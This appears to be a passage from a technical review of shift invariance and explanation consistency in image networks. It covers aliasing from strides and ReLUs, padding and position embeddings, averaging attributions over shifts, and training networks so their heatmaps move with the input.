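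Alabau-Bosque and colleagues describe the modified network as invariant "by construction", but they find that its sensitivity still rises and falls periodically with the size of the shift. They attribute this to the pooling layers, whose windows line up with the original ones only at certain shifts. VGG-16 has five pooling layers with a stride of two, so even with circular padding, exact invariance is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. The same rule applies to a five-level wavelet transform.

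### Rectifiers after a stride

Nonlinear units create new high frequencies, so removing aliasing from the strides is not enough. The sine from the earlier aliasing example has a frequency of 3/8 cycle per sample and the values 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, 1, −0.71. A ReLU turns these into 0, 0.71, 0, 0.71, 0, 0, 1, 0.

In a continuous signal, cutting off the lower half of a sine adds harmonics at even multiples of its frequency. For a sine at 3/8 cycle per sample, the first of these harmonics would be at 6/8. This is above 4/8, the highest frequency the samples can represent, so the harmonic folds back and appears as a slower wave at 2/8, a frequency that was absent from the original sine.

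A ReLU treats each sample separately, so shifting the signal by whole samples before the ReLU gives the same result as shifting it afterward. But after a stride of two, a shift of one input pixel becomes a shift of half a sample, which causes the problem. For example, a wave of 3/16 cycle per pixel passes through the stride without aliasing and becomes the sine above. If the input moves by one pixel, the layer receives the same sine half a sample later, and the ReLU now outputs 0, 0.92, 0, 0, 0.92, 0, 0.38, 0.38.

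The average of the rectified values rises 8%, from 0.302 to 0.327. So even averaging over all positions at the end can't make this network invariant to shifts, although the stride itself lost no information.

*Alias-Free ViT* addresses this by interpolating extra samples, applying the nonlinear unit, filtering out the high frequencies and then returning to the original spacing. With twice as many samples, a half-sample shift becomes a whole-sample shift, so the average in this example stays at 0.314. But after two strides, a one-pixel shift is only a quarter of a sample, and the average still changes by 2%. More interpolation would reduce the error further but make the network slower.

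Polynomials avoid the problem because they create only a limited number of harmonics, which enough interpolation can represent. But replacing the network's smooth version of the ReLU with a polynomial made classification much less accurate, so the alias-free transformer keeps the smooth ReLU and remains slightly inconsistent.

### Max pooling as an approximate modulus

Trained networks sometimes learn filters that behave like complex wavelets. In the first layers of many image classifiers, some filters resemble Gabor filters, which are waves inside a smooth window. In *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022) ask when max pooling can replace the modulus of the scattering transform.

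They first prove that the modulus is stable. Let κ be the width of the filter's frequency band, in radians per pixel, and let the image move by u₁ pixels horizontally and u₂ vertically. If the sampling is fine enough for that band and the shift is not too long, the modulus changes by at most

κ(|u₁| + |u₂|)/2

relative to its norm. With κ = π/4, the widest band that the theory allows for AlexNet, a one-pixel shift could change the modulus by up to 39%. This is a loose limit, and in their experiments the modulus was nearly invariant at all frequencies.

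A standard network has only the real part of the complex output, which equals the modulus times the cosine of the phase. Max pooling takes the largest of nine neighbouring outputs, arranged 3 × 3. If the nine phases are spread evenly around the circle, they are 40° apart, so one of them is always within 20° of the cosine's peak. The maximum is then between 94% and 100% of the modulus, and a shift hardly changes it.

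This fails at other frequencies. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of four, so a wave with a period of four pixels completes exactly one cycle between neighbouring outputs, and all nine outputs have the same phase. The maximum is then the same as any single output, and can take any value between the modulus and its negative as the image moves.

Leterme and colleagues derive a formula for the expected error, assuming that phases are uniformly distributed. It gives a root-mean-square error of about 3% of the modulus for nine evenly spaced phases and 122% for nine equal phases. Their claim about the shift stability of max pooling also depends on the conjecture, which they do not prove, that the modulus changes little across the pooling window if the filter's band is narrow enough.

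The test of this prediction used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, filters from a dual-tree wavelet transform and horizontal shifts of one pixel. Max pooling was generally unstable at the frequencies where it differed most from the modulus, which were the frequencies the theory had predicted. Filters whose output varied little horizontally were stable in any case.

The wavelet filters fit the theory better than learned filters do. Leterme and colleagues identified 26 of the 64 first-layer channels in AlexNet and 22 of the 64 in ResNet-34 as Gabor-like. On average, only 67% of the energy of those filters in AlexNet and 76% in ResNet-34 fell inside the frequency window that the theory requires. The theory therefore applies only approximately, and to fewer than half of the first-layer channels.

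Max pooling also passes the gradient only through the largest activation in each window. When a shift makes a different activation the largest, the gradient's path changes abruptly, even if the maximum value stays nearly constant.

### Padding and position embeddings

A network without any strides can still measure where an object is. If a layer pads its input with zeros, outputs near the edge differ from those in the middle. Take eight samples that all equal 1 and a filter that adds each sample to its two neighbours:

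| Layer | Output |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| 3 | 13, 22, 26, 27, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The input is the same everywhere, but after three layers every output encodes its distance from the nearest edge, which later filters can use. *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Myburgh, Mouton and Davel, 2021) cites a study showing that networks can learn filters that use the image border to detect absolute position. Deep layers respond to large parts of the image, so their filters can detect position even far from the border. Circular padding removes this border cue.

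Myburgh and colleagues also measured where in a network invariance arises. They shifted images by up to 10 pixels in each direction and compared the network's outputs for the original and shifted images at the last convolutional layer and at the final dense layer. The dense layers contributed more to invariance than the convolutional layers did, for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

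They find this surprising, but at least part of it comes from their measure, which compares the convolutional outputs without undoing the shift. A layer whose features shifted perfectly with the image would therefore get a low score. Their more useful finding is that the shift was still visible in the last convolutional maps, so the dense layers had to learn to handle each position. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that such learned invariance need not extend to the gradient.

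Standard vision transformers encode position explicitly by adding a learned vector, the position embedding, to each image patch. Each position has its own vector, so moving an object by one whole patch changes what the network computes. Without these vectors, reordering the patches would only reorder the outputs.

Relative position embeddings depend only on the distance between patches, so they avoid this problem for whole-patch shifts but not for other shifts. Cutting an image into patches is the same as applying a convolution with a stride of one patch, so with 16×16-pixel patches, only 1 displacement in 256 preserves the contents of the patches.

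Some of this position information may be unnecessary. *Alias-Free ViT* removed the position embeddings from a small XCiT model, and the model's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 70.7%. XCiT's convolutions still let it distinguish one arrangement of patches from another.

Attention, which combines information from different patches in a transformer, must also change. Standard attention compares every pair of patches and applies a nonlinear function, the softmax, to each comparison. Shifting the input by whole patches only reorders the comparisons, but shifting it by a fraction of a patch changes their values. XCiT instead compares channels, which are the features the network computes at each patch, and sums each comparison over all patches. The phase changes from a circular shift then cancel in each comparison, as they do in Fourier attributions.

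The paper also tested shifts like those of a moving camera, which bring new content into the picture. The alias-free model remained the most robust, and a standard vision transformer, ViT-Base, lost the most accuracy. But for bilinear shifts by fractions of a pixel, ViT-Base did better than the standard XCiT, Swin and CvT, all of which have convolutional layers or a hierarchy of patches. How much a network depends on position thus varies with the type of shift, so a single consistency score is not enough to measure it.

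### Grid patterns in the gradient

Strides also create a repeating pattern in the gradient, even when the network's output is stable. The first layer of a ResNet has filters 7 pixels wide and a stride of two, so the pixels along each row alternate between falling inside four filter windows and three. If all the filter weights were equal and every output had the same gradient, the pixel gradients along a row would be proportional to 4, 3, 4, 3 and so on.

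In two dimensions, these alternations form a regular grid that accounts for 4% of the gradient's power. One round of a wavelet transform assigns all of that 4% to the finest scale, even though neither the image nor the outputs vary in this example. Learned weights can make the pattern stronger or weaker. Max pooling adds zeros to the gradient because each 2 × 2 window passes its gradient back to only one of its four inputs.

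Each additional stride can add a coarser pattern. With five strides of two, the patterns repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, which are also the spacings of wavelet coefficients at five successive levels. The patterns are tied to the network's grid, so they stay in place when the object moves. Such patterns could bias the comparison of standard and adversarially trained networks.

The grid accounts for only part of the fine structure in the gradient. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace another part to the ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly at zero. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoother versions of the ReLU, made by blurring it with a Gaussian curve. Across three datasets, one of them at two image sizes, the pixel gradients contained more high-frequency power as the blur narrowed and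 the function approached an ordinary ReLU.

They conclude that the graininess of gradient maps reflects how the network makes its decisions and is not merely noise. Because the strides stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of the ReLU but doesn't show how much of the remaining structure comes from the grid. Training the same network with and without blurred pooling could help measure that.

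Mehrpanah and colleagues summarise a map's fine structure with an "expected frequency", calculated by multiplying the power at each frequency by the frequency itself and adding up the results. Circular shifts do not change the power spectrum, so this measure does not depend on the map's position. It can show that a map has become grainier after a shift, but not that the scores stayed in place while the object moved. As printed, the formula also doesn't divide by the total power, so a gradient ten times as large would have an expected frequency a hundred times as high unless the spectrum is normalised first.

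### When an explanation should change

Methods such as SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produce smoother maps in place of fine-grained, unstable ones, but Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that these methods in effect explain a smoother substitute for the network. They measure the resulting gap as the difference in expected frequency between the explanations of the original network and the substitute. A large difference shows that the substitute has lost fine structure that the original network used. A difference of zero is weaker evidence that the explanations match, because two maps with the same spectrum can highlight different places.

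The conflict between stability and faithfulness already appears in a model with one stride. Let the model read only samples 1, 3, 5 and 7, and let its output be half the sum of their squares. Apply it to the same step as before, with integrated gradients from zero and the undecimated Haar transform:

| | Original step | Shifted by one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
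| Model output | 1 | 1 |
| Pixel gradient | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Original gradient moved one place | – | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Undecimated detail scores | 0, 0, 0, ⅛, 0, 0, 0, 0 | ⅛, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The output is 1 at all eight positions of the step, so comparing outputs alone wouldn't reveal a problem. But the gradient after the shift doesn't overlap with the correctly shifted original gradient, so their cosine similarity is zero. The undecimated transform, which repaired the explanation of an invariant model, doesn't help here. It assigns all the detail score to the upward jump in the middle of the signal before the shift, and to the downward jump afterwards.

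Both explanations are right. In the original signal, the model uses sample 5, the first high sample after the upward jump, but not sample 8, the last high sample before the downward jump. After the shift, it uses the last high sample but not the first. The output stays the same because the contribution of one sample replaces that of the other. A single click shows that the model depends on position, since the output is ½ when the click falls on an odd-numbered sample and 0 when it falls on an even-numbered one.

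An explanation that gave both jumps equal credit at every position would be more stable, but it would describe a different model, such as the average of this one and a copy that reads the even-numbered samples. Someone who wants to know which features of a heartbeat matter in general may prefer that average, but checking whether a tumour detector works equally well across a scan requires the explanation to change with position, because a map that always followed the tumour would hide the places where the detector ignores part of it.

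## Averaging explanations and training models for consistent ones

The strided model reads only every second sample, so its output depends on the input's position, and its explanation therefore changes with position. Two methods address such changes without altering the transform. The first shifts the input many times and averages the realigned explanations. The second trains the network until its explanations shift with the input.

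### Averaging over all circular shifts

Take any attribution method A. For each of the N circular shifts T, shift the input, compute the attribution and shift the result back. Then average:

Ā(x) = (1/N) Σ T⁻¹A(Tx)

Mathematicians call this kind of average over a whole group of transformations a Reynolds operator. It is exactly equivariant whatever A and the network do. To see why, apply it to an input that has already moved by some shift S:

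Ā(Sx) = (1/N) Σ T⁻¹A(TSx)

Let U = TS, so that T⁻¹ = SU⁻¹. As T runs through all the circular shifts, U also runs through each of them once. Therefore

Ā(Sx) = S · (1/N) Σ U⁻¹A(Ux) = SĀ(x)

Averaging fixes the inconsistency in the earlier example of the product function with baseline (1, 0). Integrated gradients gave (1.5, 4.5) at the input (2, 3) and (2, 4) at the swapped input (3, 2). Swapping the second result back gives (4, 2), and averaging this with the first result gives (2.75, 3.25) at (2, 3). The same procedure at (3, 2) gives (3.25, 2.75), so swapping the inputs now swaps the attributions, as it should.

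The proof doesn't require an invariant network, so it is worth asking what the average explains when the network isn't one. For gradients there is an exact answer. By the chain rule, T⁻¹∇f(Tx) is the gradient of the function f(Tx), so the averaged gradient is the gradient of

f̄(x) = (1/N) Σ f(Tx)

which is a different model, one that averages its output over all positions. The same is true of integrated gradients if the shifts leave the baseline unchanged. For the strided model, f̄ is a quarter of the sum of all the squared samples. The averaged gradient of the step is ½ at each of the four high samples, wherever the step is.

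If the network is invariant to shifts, averaging wavelet scale shares in this way gives the same result as keeping the input fixed and averaging over grid offsets. However, each shift of the input requires another run of the network.

### A few sampled shifts

A full average over a 224 × 224 image takes 50,176 shifts, so in practice people sample. Which shifts they sample can matter more than how many. Averaging the strided model's gradient over shifts of 0, 2, 4 and 6 changes nothing, because the model is already invariant to even shifts, but averaging over shifts of 0 and 1 gives the same result as averaging over all eight. Likewise, a network with a total stride of 32 and circular padding needs only the 1,024 shifts of 0 to 31 pixels in each direction.

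A window of small shifts is not a group, so averaging over it is only approximately equivariant. With the 11 shifts from −5 to 5, moving the input by one sample replaces only one of the 11 realigned maps. For the strided model and the step, averaging raises the cosine similarity between the realigned gradients from 0 to 0.98.

Random sampling adds noise to an averaged explanation. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) studies averages of LRP maps over independent random versions of an input, a set-up that covers both random augmentations and SmoothGrad. The error of such an average usually falls as one over the square root of the number of samples. If each realigned map consists of a common part and an equally strong random part, two independent averages of m maps have a cosine similarity of about m/(m + 1), which is 0.5 for one map, 0.91 for ten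 and 0.98 for fifty.

Frame averaging, described in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026), gives exact equivariance with less computation. It moves each input to a standard position, runs the model there and moves the result back. If several standard positions are equally good, it averages over them. The paper applies this to predictions, but the algebra is the same for attributions. For a recording, one could shift the highest sample to the front, which requires only one attribution unless several samples tie for highest. According to the paper, frame averaging can make a continuous model discontinuous. Here, two peaks of nearly equal height would make the attribution jump, as they did when a resting heartbeat served as the baseline.

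### Averaging without shifting back

Crabbé and van der Schaar average explanations without shifting them back, which makes the result invariant instead of equivariant. This suits explanations that have no position, such as a list of the concepts present in an image. It would make a heatmap useless, because if the map moves correctly with the input, averaging it this way over all circular shifts gives every pixel the same score.

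The study tested averaging on two concept-based methods, CAV and CAR, which train a linear and a kernel classifier respectively to detect a concept in a layer's activations. On a layer whose features move with the input, these classifiers can give different answers for shifted copies of the same heartbeat or piece of clothing. Invariance rose steadily with the number of sampled shifts and became perfect once the average included all of them. CAR needed fewer samples than CAV. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the clothing images. The study treats shifts of 0 to 9 pixels as a group, but they aren't one, because a shift of 9 followed by a shift of 1 makes 10, which is outside the set.

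Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend their remedy only when the model is itself invariant, and they interpret the result as an explanation of the whole class of shifted signals. For a concept, the result is the fraction of shifted copies in which the classifier detects that concept. They prefer methods that are robust by design. *HiLRP* attempts to provide such a method for attributions on transformers. Its rules for dividing relevance make it equivariant without averaging.

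### DAVE

*DAVE* combines averaging with a change to the gradient. It writes each layer of a vision transformer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where B is a constant and L(X) is a linear operation that depends on the input. In an attention layer, L contains the attention weights. By the product rule, the layer's derivative has two parts:

derivative = L(X) + (the change in L as X changes, applied to X)

DAVE keeps L(X), the "effective transformation", and drops the other part of the gradient because that part can amplify tiny changes in the input. For example, half the sum of squares can be written as (x/2)·x, so its effective transformation is x/2, half its gradient. Multiplying this by the input gives scores of xᵢ²/2, the same as integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

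Dropping the other part gives no credit to a patch that matters only because it directs attention to another patch. If x₁ in the product x₁x₂ is an attention weight and x₂ the value it multiplies, the scores at (2, 3) are (0, 6). *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts attribution as a two-player game on the network's graph, also holds the attention weights fixed. When its method let gradients through the whole attention block, its localisation score fell from 0.711 to 0.624. So holding them fixed makes maps fall on the object more often, but that doesn't show that the omitted part had no effect on the output.

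The averaging step then follows the formula above, with two changes. It samples 50 transformed copies and also adds noise to each copy:

1. Transform the noisy image with a random flip, rotation and shift.
2. Compute the effective transformation, which takes one modified forward and backward pass.
3. Undo the flip, rotation and shift on the result.
4. Average the 50 results and multiply by the original pixels.

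Realigning the explanations of shifted inputs and averaging them removes patterns fixed to the patch grid, because realignment moves these patterns to a different place each time. For example, the gradient pattern 4, 3, 4, 3 of a strided layer averages to 3.5 everywhere over one even and one odd shift.

Two successive 15° rotations make a 30° rotation, which exceeds DAVE's limit of 20°, so the transformations do not form a group and the exact proof doesn't apply. *DAVE* acknowledges this and proves only that the averaging leaves a perfectly equivariant map unchanged and never increases a map's norm, assuming that the transformations preserve the norm. Both properties would also hold for an average that removed nothing.

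The neighbourhood also includes transformations that are not small. Half of the copies are mirror images, and on standard transformers, the noisiest copies contain the image at half strength plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87.

### Benchmarks and ablations

*DAVE* reports two localisation tests on four transformers. In the grid test, the network receives four images of different classes in a 2 × 2 arrangement, and the score is the share of positive attribution in the cell with the right class. A uniform map would score 25%. In the box test, the score is the share of positive attribution inside a box around the object:

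| Network | Grid, DAVE | Grid, best other method | Box, DAVE | Box, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.2% | 58.4% | 78.6% | 80.8% |
| DeiT-B | 63.5% | 55.5% | 82.2% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-III-B | 65.8% | 53.8% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| DINO-B | 51.3% | 50.0% | 83.4% | 82.3% |

The best competing method is transformer-specific in every case. Gradient times input reached only 30% to 33% in the grid test. DAVE also had the flattest curves on ViT-B and DeiT-III-B when the researchers deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first, so the pixels it ranked low mattered little to the prediction.

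It is hard to tell how much of this comes from averaging over shifts. The paper gives example maps for each stage of the method, but no localisation scores for the separate stages. In the maps, the grid pattern fades once the transformed copies are included in the average. B-cos networks, which are built to supply their own explanations, provide some indirect evidence. DAVE improved on those explanations by 4.3 points in the grid test for a B-cos transformer with ordinary patches, but by only 0.8 points for one that begins with convolutions. *Playing the Network Backward* offers the same averaging as an option and reports that it removes the same grid artefact.

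The choice of 50 samples is based on a convergence test and on localisation and deletion scores, which stopped improving beyond 50. The convergence test is less informative than it looks. It measures how much each new sample changes the running average, and because sample m has a weight of 1/m, that change shrinks quickly even when the average is still some way from its limit. Running the method twice with different random seeds would measure the remaining noise directly.

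### Evidence that depends on position

Averaging can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a model outputs the first sample's value and ignores the rest. A full average of gradient times input gives each sample an eighth of its value. For the original step, the four high samples get ⅛ each, totalling ½, although the model's output is 0. An averaged map could hide a tumour detector's blind spots in the same way.

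Researchers can easily guard against this by publishing the outputs f(Tx) and the spread of the realigned maps next to the average, since the computation already produces everything they need. The average is a fair summary if the outputs and maps hardly vary, but if they vary a lot, the variation is probably more important than the average.

### Equivariance as a training signal

The training approach has a forerunner in weakly supervised segmentation, which tries to outline objects using training labels that only name them. Researchers in this field often start from coarse class activation maps. These maps change when the image is rescaled, whereas a correct outline would simply be rescaled too. *Self-supervised Scale Equivariant Network for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2019) trained a network with two branches to reduce this mismatch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised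 Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, extended the idea to other transformations with a method called SEAM. For an image I, a heatmap F and a transformation T, its penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps:

‖F(TI) − T F(I)‖₁

A constant heatmap satisfies this penalty perfectly, just as it gets a perfect equivariance score. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem with SEAM, which also refines each heatmap by comparing similar pixels. When they applied the penalty between two refined maps, the network soon assigned every pixel to the same class. They fixed this by comparing each refined map with the unrefined map from the other branch.

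They compared the maps with outlines drawn by people, which the penalty doesn't use. On a standard collection of photographs, the average overlap with those outlines rose from 47.4% to 49.9% with the penalty alone, and to 55.4% with the full method. So consistency improved the maps, but most of the gain came from the refinement.

### What a perfect penalty would achieve

For gradient maps, if training with the penalty succeeded completely, the network's output would also be exactly invariant to the shift. Complete success means that ∇f(Tx) = T∇f(x) for every input x and some circular shift T. The gradient of f(Tx) with respect to x is T⁻¹∇f(Tx), which then equals ∇f(x). Two functions with the same gradient everywhere differ by a constant, so f(Tx) = f(x) + c. Some number N of shifts returns the signal to its starting position, so Nc = 0, which gives c = 0 and f(Tx) = f(x).

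In practice, training only reduces the penalty on a sample of images and transformations, so it guarantees much less. Invariance also doesn't imply that a network relies on relevant features. A network that recognises horses by a watermark could do so equally well wherever the watermark appears, and its heatmaps could follow the watermark perfectly.

### A loss based on searching for evidence

Jiao and colleagues start from the same general objective:

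task loss + λ × (mismatch between A(TX) and T A(X))

They object to earlier methods that use gradient-based maps for A, because two such maps can agree without reflecting what drives the prediction. Their method searches for regions that are sufficient for the prediction. It divides the image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time to a blank image, each time choosing the region that most improves a score q. This score combines the network's confidence, the probability of the predicted class from the chosen regions, and the drop in that probability when those regions are removed from the image. The search stops when the chosen regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7.

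The result is an ordered list of regions. During training, the network receives the flipped image, and the corresponding flipped regions become the target. At each step, the target region r* should beat every remaining region r by a margin δ, so the loss is the average of

ReLU(q(r) − q(r*) + δ)

over all these comparisons. A further term, ReLU(0.7 − p + δ), requires the complete list to give the flipped image a class probability p of at least 0.7 plus the margin. The loss applies only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area. One epoch on ImageNet took 5.4 hours, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training.

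Flips are convenient for this method because, if the regions form a regular grid, flipping the image maps each region exactly onto another. After a one-pixel shift, the regions would no longer line up with the grid, so training on small shifts would have the same grid problem as decimated wavelets.

### Accuracy, robustness and consistency

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the stability score of ViT-B rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. For the larger ViT-L, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23 and accuracy again fell by 0.3 points. On the full ImageNet, the trained ViT-B reached 82.6% accuracy, versus 82.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also did better on corrupted images and on photographs of objects in unusual poses.

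Jiao and colleagues tested two convolutional networks on transformed images. The accuracies before and after their training were:

| Test images | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | ConvNeXt-B, before | ConvNeXt-B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.34% | 80.22% | 83.75% | 83.45% |
| Translated by cropping | 72.58% | 72.61% | 78.07% | 77.94% |
| Rotated | 67.65% | 68.34% | 75.38% | 75.22% |
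| Warped at the corners | 77.82% | 78.45% | 80.04% | 80.83% |
| Reduced in size | 75.82% | 76.67% | 78.89% | 79.71% |

Consistency improved a little under scaling and warping but hardly changed under translation. Consistency under flips evidently doesn't carry over to shifts automatically. According to the text, ViT-B showed gains under all four transformations, but the table it refers to doesn't contain them.

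The link between consistent evidence and accuracy is also uncertain. GC and CGC, two earlier methods that align gradient-based maps, reached 82.5% accuracy on the full ImageNet, almost the same as the new method, but they did not improve the stability score on the 100-class subset.

### Checks for agreeable but empty maps

The main measures of explanation quality use the same search as the training loss. Insertion, for example, tracks the class probability as the search adds regions, and it rose from 0.45 to 0.68 on ViT-B. But the loss directly rewards high probabilities from partial images, so the network may just have become used to images with most regions blacked out. Training it on the same partial images with only the ordinary classification loss would test this. The paper includes a similar ablation, which removes the ranking term, but reports only accuracy for it. The term made little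 difference to accuracy on most images but raised it from 45.5% to 53.1% on noisy ones.

Smaller highlighted regions could explain much of the rise in the stability score from 0.14 to 0.27. The score divides the overlap of the two highlighted regions by their combined area. If that area exceeds two thirds of the image, the score is also multiplied by the fraction of the image outside both regions. On average, the highlighted region covered 55% of the image before training and 31% after. Two unrelated regions would score about 0.08 at the first size and about 0.18 at the second. This estimate is rough, especially since the preprint also gives areas of 24% and 37% for what appears to be the same network.

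Jiao and colleagues ran two checks with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method that their loss doesn't use. The first measured how well the maps fell on the labelled object. On ViT-B, the share of the highlighted region inside the object's box rose from 74.0% to 75.0%, while the fraction of images with a hit fell from 86.6% to 86.4%. On ViT-L, both measures rose by 6 to 7 points, but CGC did marginally better. They conclude that the improvement carries over only partly to a different explanation method. In the second check, replacing the network's weights with random ones visibly changed the maps, so the maps depend on what the network learned, but this doesn't show that it learned better reasons.

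A more direct check would be to plant a known false cue, such as a watermark, and test whether consistency training makes the network rely on it less. Even if it did, the method would only help people who can change the network. An auditor explaining a decision a hospital's system made last month can't retrain the system first, because the new network's explanation would not apply to the old network's decision.
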